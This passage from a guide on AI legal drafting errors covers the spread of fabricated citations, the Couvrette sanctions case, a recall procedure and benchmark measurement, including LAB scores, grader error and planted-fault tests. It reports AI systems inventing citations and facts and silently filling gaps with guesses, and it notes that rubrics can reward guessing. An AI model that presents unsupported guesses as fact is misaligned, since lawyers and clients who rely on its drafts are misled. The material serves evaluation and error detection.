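4. Mitigation: professional bodies track known errors, for example in legal citation services, so that nobody relies on them again.
5. Resilience: licensing boards update their guidance every two years, and a national clearinghouse collects reports of AI errors.

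Nobody knows how often errors spread. Haber cites the 979 decisions in Charlotin's database as of March 2026, but an entry there shows only that somebody caught a false citation, not that anyone outside the case had copied it. In *Shahid*, a false case got from a draft into a court order, but the appeal stopped it there. The scientific references persisted in later versions of the same papers, which is different from spreading to new ones.

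Haber concedes part of this in the footnotes. In one, Haber writes that the effect is hard to prove because catching an error hides what would have happened otherwise, and that an absence of known cases does not prove there are none. In another, Haber acknowledges that the article proposes no formal method for detecting the effect. This makes the theory hard to refute, but it also gives regulators no way to tell whether a new rule has worked.

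A reasonable test would be to search later briefs and opinions from unrelated disputes for the invented case names in Charlotin's database. If many turned up, Haber's argument for regulation would be much stronger, but if almost none did, courts could concentrate on the lawyers who first file the false citations.

Much of the proposal would make sense even if errors never spread. Better models and checks before use prevent individual mistakes, and Haber says regulation should go beyond that. But in one study Haber cites, which was not peer reviewed, people shown highlighted warnings about possible errors still found only 54% of the omissions, and looking into inaccuracies made the task take up to 61% longer.

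Marking known fakes in citation services and sharing reports of errors are the measures aimed most directly at spread. They seem worthwhile even on the present evidence, because little effort would be wasted if spread turned out to be rare. A mark in a citation service would have warned any lawyer who found the false cases in the *Shahid* order, but it would not help with an invented governing law in a private memo.

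Haber is more convincing about documents like that memo. Opposing counsel has a reason to look for mistakes in a brief, but contracts, internal legal analysis and compliance filings often go into use without that kind of scrutiny. Errors in them could spread for years before anybody noticed. For now, the firm that produced the documents is in the best position to trace the errors, and it doesn't need a new regulation to do so.

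### Reading five documents out of 40

Suppose the partner picks five of the 40 summaries at random and reads them closely. If two of the 40 are faulty, the chance that the sample misses both is (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%. The partner would have to read 31 summaries to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the faulty ones.

If ten of the 40 summaries share an error, the sample misses all ten 22% of the time. If all 40 share it, the sample always includes it.

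But the reader also has to notice the error. In the experiment with primary care doctors, at least 65% missed each serious error, so suppose the partner has a 35% chance of noticing this one. How much the other copies help depends on why the partner missed the error in the first. If the partner's attention lapsed, each copy gives them another chance to notice it. If the partner believes that Delaware law governs every Calder contract, the error will look normal in every copy.

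| Faulty summaries among the 40 | Sample includes one | Partner notices, if each copy gives a new chance | Partner notices, if missing one means missing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 78% | 37% | 27% |
| 40 | 100% | 88% | 35% |

Real readers probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. When all 40 summaries contain the error, checking one summary against its contract is more useful than reading five summaries on their own, because the contract doesn't depend on the partner's assumption.

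The partner can also improve the sample by finding out how the agent produced the summaries. If it gave ten contracts to each of four subagents and one subagent made the same mistake in all ten of its summaries, a random sample of five would miss that subagent's work 22% of the time. A sample of one summary from each subagent would always include the mistake, and the partner would have only four summaries to read. The partner should also read the form and the prompt, since a mistake in either could affect all 40.

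Any error the partner finds in the sample is a reason to check the other 35 summaries as well as correct that copy, because the others may contain the same error.

### Correcting one brief out of three

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon about a family winery, the plaintiffs' side corrected the errors that their opponents had pointed out and went no further. Mondaq gives the sequence of filings in 2025:

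| Date | Plaintiffs' filing | Nonexistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Motion for summary judgment | 2 |
| 4 April | Response to the defendants' motion | 7 more |
| Late April | Notice of errata | Dealt only with the first 2 |
| 2 May | Reply brief | 6 more |

The defendants reported the first two cases on 4 April, the same day the plaintiffs filed the brief with seven more. The notice of errata arrived three weeks later and didn't mention those seven. The reply brief followed about a week after that. It also had false quotations from seven real cases and one from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a standard legal reference work.

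After the defendants asked for sanctions, the plaintiffs filed a second notice, but the court found its changes superficial. The plaintiffs had deleted some fabricated quotations without changing the surrounding text. In other places, they had removed only the quotation marks and kept the false statement of law. The argument still relied on the same invented law, and readers now had fewer signs that it was invented.

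In December 2025 the court ordered the plaintiffs' California lawyer to pay $15,500, at $500 for each of 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations. In March 2026 it awarded the defendants a further $94,704.38 in fees and costs, and ordered a local lawyer who had not taken a meaningful part in the case to pay 15% of that. The court also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, both for the false citations and for breaches of local rules, so we can't tell whether a full correction in April would have saved the case.

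The three briefs were produced the same way, though they had no false citation in common. The court found no evidence that the California lawyer had checked any of the legal arguments, and one of the plaintiffs had allegedly drafted the briefs. After the first two fake citations came to light, someone should have checked every citation in the two briefs already filed and stopped work on the third until a lawyer could check it too.

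### How to trace and recall an error

When somebody finds an error that may have spread, the firm should stop sending out related documents and work through five steps:

1. Find where the error began.
2. List every document built from that source.
3. Correct the source.
4. Regenerate or amend the other documents.
5. Notify everyone who relied on them.

The firm can find the origin by working backwards from the document in which the error turned up. For the Orrin licence, the closing checklist leads to the memo, the memo to the list of consents, and the list to the summary of contract 17. The agent's log then shows whether the guess about Delaware law began in that summary or came from the form. An error in the form may affect all 40 summaries. If the guess began in the summary, the firm should still check the governing law in the others, because the model may have guessed more than once.

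The list of affected documents should come from a record of what each author or agent used. This record is much easier to keep while drafting than to reconstruct later. One line per document is enough, with the template, the prompt, the source files and their dates. Searching for the incorrect wording is a useful second check, but it can't find a conclusion that uses different words or a task missing from a checklist. The list of affected documents should also include emails, slides and anything people copied by hand.

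The firm should correct the source before anything that depends on it. If it fixes the memo before the summary, the next agent that reads the old summary will put the error back. The firm should also delete old copies of the source, or at least label them clearly as outdated, because an agent that finds only an old copy will probably follow it.

How to repair the other documents depends on how much people have changed them. If nobody has edited the list of consents, the agent can produce a new one from the corrected summaries. If the partner has spent a day on the memo, it's safer to amend the affected passages by hand, because a new draft would lose the partner's work and might introduce new errors. Either way, somebody should compare the old and new versions and repeat the checks on citations, open items and conditions. An amendment has to change the conclusion as well as the fact, so removing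 the word "Delaware" from the summary isn't enough if the memo still says that three contracts require consent.

Finally, the firm should tell everyone who received an affected document, including people who may have passed it on. Sending a corrected version without comment isn't enough, because the buyer may already have acted on the first one. A useful notice might read:

> In our memo of 3 March, we said that three contracts require consent to the merger. The Orrin licence may require it too. We assumed that Delaware law governs the licence, but our copy is incomplete and we do not know which law applies. Please do not rely on page 4 of the memo or on the closing checklist, and tell us if you have sent either to your lenders. We have asked the seller for the missing pages. We have also checked the governing law in the other 39 summaries against the contracts and found no similar mistake.

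The notice identifies the wrong statement, the documents that contain it and the decision it could affect. The first notice in *Couvrette* lacked this notice's last sentence, which the firm can write only after doing the work. If the error has reached a court, the lawyer should also file the correction there and list every affected filing, including any that the other side hasn't noticed.

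## How to measure these failures in a drafting system

A firm that has had to recall a memo will want to know how often its drafting system makes that kind of mistake, and whether another system would do better. To find out, the firm has to give the system many tasks with known requirements and count the errors in the drafts, because it can't learn either from tracing one error.

An evaluation can score a drafting system in two ways. The criterion pass rate is the share of grading criteria, across all tasks, that the system's documents meet. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the system meets every criterion. The same system can score 96% on the first and 27% on the second, so a buyer should ask which rate a supplier is quoting.

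### How the Legal Agent Benchmark works

Many of the published figures for legal drafting come from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026 by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, explain that the company split real client matters into tasks that a partner might give an associate. Each task has an instruction of about 50 words, a folder of documents, a document to produce, and a rubric of pass/fail criteria that the agent never sees. The first version had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria.

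One of the tasks resembles the Calder job. A fictional buyer is paying $458 million for a company called Crestview Software Solutions, and the data room holds eight important contracts and other files that may not matter. The agent has to find the contract clauses that a change of owner would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files, and the rubric has between four and nine criteria for each, 57 in all. One criterion requires the memo to state that a licence would stop being exclusive, and another requires it to add up the financial exposure.

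A language model grades the memo, marking each of the 57 criteria as passed or failed. A memo that meets only 56 fails the task. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the deal's economics or surface after closing.

That standard suits a client who will rely on the memo as it stands. It is less informative for a firm that plans to review every draft, because a memo that misses one criterion and a memo that misses 30 both score zero, even though the first needs far less work. Such a firm should also ask how many criteria a typical draft misses.

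LawSites, a blog on legal technology, points out that Harvey and its research partners decided what good legal work looks like, and that Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject. It adds that this doesn't make the benchmark unreliable. Other organisations now run the benchmark, which reduces the concern, but they still use Harvey's tasks and rubrics.

### Scores from different versions of the test

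Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both test models on a set of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks 44 models using a modified version of Harvey's harness, the software that gives a model tools and files and ends the job. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a draft with a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* covers the public tasks, which now number 1,749. Harvey also tested models itself soon after the launch, and *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives the results.

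| Who ran the test | Tasks | Grading | Highest all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, November 2026 | 120 private | Average of two model graders | 27.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 120 private | Average of three model graders, with a hallucination check | 20.8% (Astra for Law 6.2) |
| Mercor, October 2026 | Public set | A model grader, one attempt at each task | 27.4% |
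| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Private set | Average over graders from several model families | 7.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The rows are separate tests, so the gap between 27.1% and 20.8% does not show that Gemini is the better drafter. The scores of models that appear on both of the first two leaderboards show how much the rules matter. Qwen 4 Max scored 21.3% with Vals AI and 9.4% with Artificial Analysis, and Grok 4.7 scored 18.3% and 9.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores were much closer, at 16.3% and 15.0%. Artificial Analysis found an average of 0.36 material hallucinations per task from Qwen, 0.74 from Grok and 0.06 from Astra, so the hallucination check probably explains much of the difference between the leaderboards, although their harnesses and graders differ too.

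The ranking at the top of each leaderboard is also less certain than it looks from scores given to a decimal place. Vals AI has two graders judge each of 120 tasks, which gives 240 verdicts per model. Gemini has 65 passes, and the two models tied at 25.0% have 60 each. If we treat the score as a proportion of 120 tasks, the 95% interval for Gemini is about 20% to 36%.

Scores on the public set have risen quickly. In late August, Mercor ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 17.8%. Some of the rise may come from training on the public tasks, which Harvey invites developers to do. The set has also grown since the launch. Harvey trained its own version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and reports that the trained model completed almost twice as many tasks as the original, a gain of nine percentage points. Those tasks were held out of the training, but Harvey is reporting on its own product.

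A firm considering a product can't assume that it will score the same as the model inside it. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, a harness designed for legal work raised a model's criterion pass rate from 40.3% to 69.1% without any change to the model.

Small faults in the test can also change an all-pass rate. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set because no draft could meet them. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the graders couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, which made amended contracts hard to judge, and fixed the problem. File-name rules can matter too. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains that its first version required files to have the exact name given in the instructions, whereas Harvey accepts a near match.

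### Why 96% of criteria can mean 27% of tasks

If a system has a 94% chance of meeting each of a task's 57 criteria, and the results are independent, it will pass the whole task only about 3% of the time (0.94^57). At 96.3%, Gemini's criterion pass rate in the Vals AI test, it would pass about 12% of the time.

Gemini actually passed 27.1% of tasks. One reason may be that tasks vary in size. In the original public set, rubrics ranged from 23 to 194 criteria. At 96.3% per criterion, a system would pass 42% of tasks with 23 criteria and almost none with 194, so the short tasks raise the average.

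Size alone can't explain the difference, however. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 1,251 tasks then in the public set. It met 82.8% of the criteria and passed 11.8% of the tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed only 1.3% of the tasks, even with just 23 criteria in each. The failures must therefore cluster, with few or none in some tasks and many in others.

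One mistake can make a draft fail several criteria. In a run with another model, GPT-5.5, the agent opened all 28 files for a memo on data protection but analysed the wrong legal decision. It missed a company, a date and a legal exception that the rubric required. The guess about Delaware law could make the Calder memo fail separate criteria on the governing law, the need for consent, the severity of the risk and the recommendation.

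Clustering of failures affects how a firm should read a score. Two systems could each write 50 drafts and fail 100 criteria, giving them the same criterion pass rate. If the first fails two criteria in every draft, it finishes none. If the second fails ten criteria in each of ten drafts, it finishes the other 40, for an all-pass rate of 80%. A reviewer still has to check all 50 of the second system's drafts, because nothing on the page shows which 40 are finished.

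Geng and Liu note that nobody has given the public tasks to lawyers under controlled conditions, so there is no human score for comparison. They use 100% as the human standard because a finished document should meet every criterion, not because lawyers have been shown to achieve it. An all-pass rate of 27% shows how far a system is from a perfect score on the rubric, but a careful associate might also miss one criterion in 57 fairly often.

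### How grader mistakes change the score

All these scores depend on model graders, which sometimes disagree with lawyers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, measured how often. Three attorneys and three models each marked the same 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers. The attorneys individually agreed with the majority of their group on 83.4% of the criteria. GPT-5.4, which became the benchmark's grader, gave a pass where the attorneys' majority gave a fail on 5.6% of the criteria, and did the reverse on 7.0%. In total, it disagreed with the majority on about one criterion in eight, slightly less often than the individual attorneys did.

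When the researchers converted those marks into all-pass verdicts, GPT-5.4 and the majority agreed on 86.7% of the answers. That is reassuring for short rubrics, since these answers averaged fewer than eight criteria each. With 57 criteria, a grader has many more chances to make a mistake that changes the verdict.

If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and its mistakes are independent, a draft that meets all 57 criteria will pass only 56% of the time (0.99^57). With a 2.3% chance, a system that wrote only perfect drafts would have an all-pass rate of about 27%, the same as Gemini's. Gemini failed 3.7% of its criteria, so the grader's mistakes could account for a fair part of the gap between Gemini's score and 100%.

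LAB's graders can't be making independent mistakes at the 7% rate, because then even perfect drafts would pass less than 2% of the time. LAB's criteria may be easier to judge, or the mistakes may cluster as the drafts' failures do. Graders also make mistakes that raise the score, such as passing a memo because they overlooked its one real omission.

Averaging several graders, as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis do, reduces the effect of one that is unusually strict or lenient, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Comparing a grader only with other models also fails to catch mistakes they share. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, found that several rubric tests compare their graders only with other models or publish no agreement figures.

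Model graders may also be less accurate on text written by models, which is what they most often have to grade. *BenGER* (2026) tested model graders on answers to German legal problems. The grader's marks for whether the result was right correlated with an expert's at 0.76 for answers written by people and 0.62 for answers written by models. The human marks were an imprecise standard, because the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The study also had few reviewers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

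A firm comparing products should therefore ask how often the grader agreed with lawyers on drafts that models wrote, graded with rubrics as long as the ones in the test. A difference of two or three points between products means little without that figure.

### The Parthenon study and checks before release

Geng and Liu studied why agents fail LAB tasks and whether a better harness would help. They ran ten combinations of model and harness on all 1,251 tasks, for a total of 12,510 runs. Four of the combinations used Parthenon, a harness they designed themselves.

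They first sorted the 15,171 criteria that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose harness. A program assigned each failure to a class by searching the criterion's title and the grader's explanation for keywords.

| What went wrong | Share of failed criteria |
|---|---|
| Left out a fact, party or document | 23.1% |
| Left out a number, date, threshold or formula | 16.5% |
| Left out or misapplied a legal rule | 9.6% |
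| Wrong type of document, or a missing section | 8.5% |
| Did not deal with a required issue or clause | 6.2% |
| Wrong or missing rating of severity or impact | 4.1% |
| Missing link to a source | 4.0% |
| No remedy or next step | 3.4% |
| Other | 24.5% |

A tenth class, for failing to reconcile related documents, had only 18 cases. Keyword sorting is crude and left a quarter of the failures without a useful label. Still, judging by the table, missing thresholds seem to belong to one of the largest groups of errors.

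Many of these failures came after the agent had opened the right files. In one run, an agent summarizing loan terms opened all seven documents but left out two caps, one of 15% and one of $7.5 million. OverclaimBench measures whether agents opened their files, so a test of that kind would not have detected these omissions.

Before the agent starts drafting, Parthenon gives it tools for inspecting files, a catalogue of legal rules and a written procedure for the task. The agent must then check its draft before delivering it. One tool searches the source files for every figure in the draft and flags any that it can't find. Another does the same for dates and deadlines, and a third compares the draft with a list of the sections that such a document needs. The agent must also check its citations.

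| Model | Criterion pass rate, before and after | Tasks passed in full, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2%, 82.0% | 14, 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6%, 77.8% | 14, 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8%, 89.9% | 47, 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8%, 90.2% | 148, 150 |

Geng and Liu emphasise gains of 7.4 to 13.8 percentage points in the criterion pass rate, a range that excludes Haiku's gain of 6.2 points. The share of tasks passed in full roughly tripled for the weaker systems but rose only from 11.8% to 12.0% for Sonnet.

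Each task had about 60 criteria on average, and Sonnet failed about ten of them without Parthenon and about six with it. The reviewer therefore has about four fewer problems to fix in a typical draft, but receives almost the same number of drafts that need no fixes. Parthenon probably helped most on tasks that Sonnet had done badly, without removing every error from them.

Geng and Liu tested the whole package at once, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the checks before release. The written procedures are a bigger concern. Parthenon has 1,251 of them, and the harness selects one using the benchmark task's identifier. Geng and Liu took care to keep answers and rubric wording out of the procedures, but the agent can still learn from advice written for a particular task what a good answer to that task covers. The paper reports no test on tasks without such a procedure. A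 law firm won't have one written for its next deal, so its gain could be smaller.

Harvey's analysis gives some independent support for the checks. In the May results, agents that checked a draft and then changed it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, and those that drafted without review had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are sizeable given that the best model scored 7.1%. However, the agents chose whether to revise, and those that did may have been better at the job anyway.

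One of Geng and Liu's additions, a prepared summary of each source file, did not improve agents' accuracy on tasks with many documents. Accuracy fell most on detailed fact-finding, where agents used the summary instead of the file. The firm's memo on the Orrin licence went wrong in the same way.

### What a rubric does not penalise

None of Parthenon's ten error classes is for invented facts, because a rubric lists what a draft should contain. A memo that covers all 57 points and adds a false one gets full marks under an ordinary rubric.

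Artificial Analysis added its hallucination check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which drafts the professionals preferred. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the leading systems on its leaderboard, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9% overall. GPT-6 Astra met only 90.6% of the criteria but scored almost the same, 8.6%, with about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. A firm that looked only at criterion pass rates would choose Muse Spark and then have far more hallucinations to find.

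A hallucination check should catch "Delaware law governs the licence" if no file supports it. It may miss a draft that hides the missing choice of law behind "the applicable law", since that phrase isn't false. It also gives no credit to a junior lawyer who marks the gap in brackets.

A badly written rubric can reward guessing. Suppose a contract summary has ten fields, the files answer eight of them, and the grader gives one point for each correct entry. A system that fills in those eight correctly and writes "not found" in the other two scores 8. A system that also guesses the last two, with a 50% chance of getting each right, scores 9 on average. A developer who chooses by score will pick the system that guesses. Most tests of factual knowledge likewise favour a guess over "I don't know".

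The remedy is to decide in advance which fields can't be filled from the files and give a point for each one the system marks "not found". The honest system then scores 10 and the guesser scores 8. A system that writes "not found" everywhere scores 2, because it loses the eight points for facts that were in the files. A test with only blanks would give that system full marks, so the test must also include facts the system can find.

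### CoCoBench and the link between claim and authority

LAB gives the agent a closed set of documents, and Vals AI runs the test without internet access. LAB scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent that searches case law will cite the right case for a claim. Thomson Reuters built CoCoBench partly to measure this. The company sells CoCounsel Legal, an AI product for lawyers, and uses the benchmark to decide whether the product is ready.

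Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, describes an evaluation for which attorneys wrote hundreds of tasks, each with supporting documents and a model answer. The evaluation covers both the finished document and the record of what the system cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim. In one task, a client sends an antitrust complaint and asks about possible defences. The complaint is the only document supplied, so the system has to find the law itself.

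Many audits of reference accuracy ask only whether a source exists. According to Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, CoCoBench puts each claim into one of five groups:

- the source properly supports it;
- it has no citation;
- it rests on incorrect reasoning;
- its authority is fabricated;
- it cites the wrong source.

CoCoBench also separates degrees of misattribution. The drafter can narrow the claim when the cited passage partly supports a reasonable inference, but has to replace the citation when the real support appears only in a different case. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, and so would LAB's pass/fail criteria unless someone had written one for each citation.

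The published results are less informative than the design. Attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and preferred it to the expert's model answer on nearly 40% of them. This suggests that the expert answers weren't perfect either. But Thomson Reuters is reporting on its own product and gives no rates for the five groups of claims, and an attorney's preference doesn't show that a document is free of errors. A buyer could reasonably ask the company for the rate of wrong-source citations.

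### A test with planted faults

None of these benchmarks directly measures how often a system fills a blank without flagging it. A firm can measure this by removing facts from the files of its own closed matters, where it already knows the right answers.

Suppliers have begun to publish small tests of this sort. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Legora, a legal software company, planted four errors in a set of accounts and that Astra found them all, including a £500,000 gap. This is encouraging, but a system that catches only half of such errors would find all four about 6% of the time. The test also measures whether a model can find mistakes in somebody else's document, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own.

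For a drafting test, the firm should plant three kinds of fault and record which of four ways the system deals with each.

| Planted fault | Flagged | Asked | Assumed openly | Filled silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank: remove the pages that name the governing law | "[Governing law not known]" | "Which state's law governs?" | "I have assumed Delaware law." | "Delaware law governs." |
| Incomplete threshold: give the figure of $250,000 but not what to measure | "[Measure of value to be confirmed]" | "Do you mean payments or licence fees?" | "I have used last year's payments." | A clause that counts only licence fees |
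| Unsupported claim: add an email saying Orrin has consented, with no consent in the files | "[No written consent in the data room]" | "Can the seller send the consent?" | "I have assumed the email is right." | "Orrin has consented to the merger." |

A draft that writes around the gap or avoids the subject belongs in the last column, and so does a lucky guess.

The firm should also test thresholds that the instructions state in full, since a system can drop conditions from those too. The grader checks whether the draft keeps the amount, the period and the measure, and whether it explains any change.

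Each matter also needs a second version with the missing page or document restored. If the system still writes "[Governing law not known]" when the page is there, it is flagging too much. Ideally, the restored page names a less common choice, such as New Jersey law. A draft that says "Delaware" then shows that the model ignored the page and used the usual answer.

The test should use the same prompt, template and tools as the firm's real work, because the score measures the whole system. Somebody who doesn't know which system wrote each draft should sort the results, and a second person should sort a sample. This is easier than grading a LAB task, because the firm knows where it made each gap, but grading mistakes can still distort the count. If the system silently fills 30 of 200 gaps, and the grader misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 170, the firm will count about 35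 or 36 silent fills.

Finally, the firm should set aside half of the matters and not look at them while it improves its prompts. Otherwise, it may write instructions that fix only the particular gaps in the matters it has seen, and wrongly conclude from the higher score that the system has improved in general.

### How to read the result

Suppose the test has 200 blanks. The system flags 110, asks about 25, fills 35 with a stated assumption and fills 30 silently. The silent-fill rate is 30/200, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion.

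That interval assumes that the blanks are independent trials, which may not be true if the firm put five in each of 40 documents. A system that doesn't detect that the end of a contract is missing may fill every blank that depends on those pages. In the extreme case, it fills all five blanks in six documents and none in the other 34. The count of filled blanks is still 30, but the firm has only 40 independent results, not 200.

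A common correction divides the number of blanks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of blanks per document and *r* is the correlation between blanks in the same document (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together).

| Correlation within a document | Equivalent number of separate blanks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 11% to 21% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 8% to 26% |
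| 1 | 40 | 7% to 29% |

The firm can narrow the interval by using more documents with fewer blanks in each. Running the same 40 documents again will show whether the system is consistent, but not how it would handle other documents.

Clustering also changes how many documents are affected when 15% of blanks are silently filled. If the blanks fail independently, about 22 of the 40 documents will have at least one silent fill (1 − 0.85^5, or 56%). If all the blanks in a document always fail together, only six will. The firm should therefore report the share of documents with a silent fill as well as the share of blanks, for the same reason that LAB needs two rates.

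Detecting small differences between systems takes a much larger test. Suppose a rival system silently fills 20 of 200 blanks, or 10%, compared with 15% for the first system. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the rival being about 1.5 points worse to 11.5 points better. To have a good chance of detecting a real 5-point difference, the firm would need about 680 separate blanks for each system. Giving both systems the same matters and comparing them blank by blank will usually reduce that number.

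A system that silently fills none of 200 separate blanks in a test could still have a true silent-fill rate as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a firm with 20 deals a year and 12 open items in each would have three or four silent fills a year, so somebody still has to compare the list of open items with each draft.
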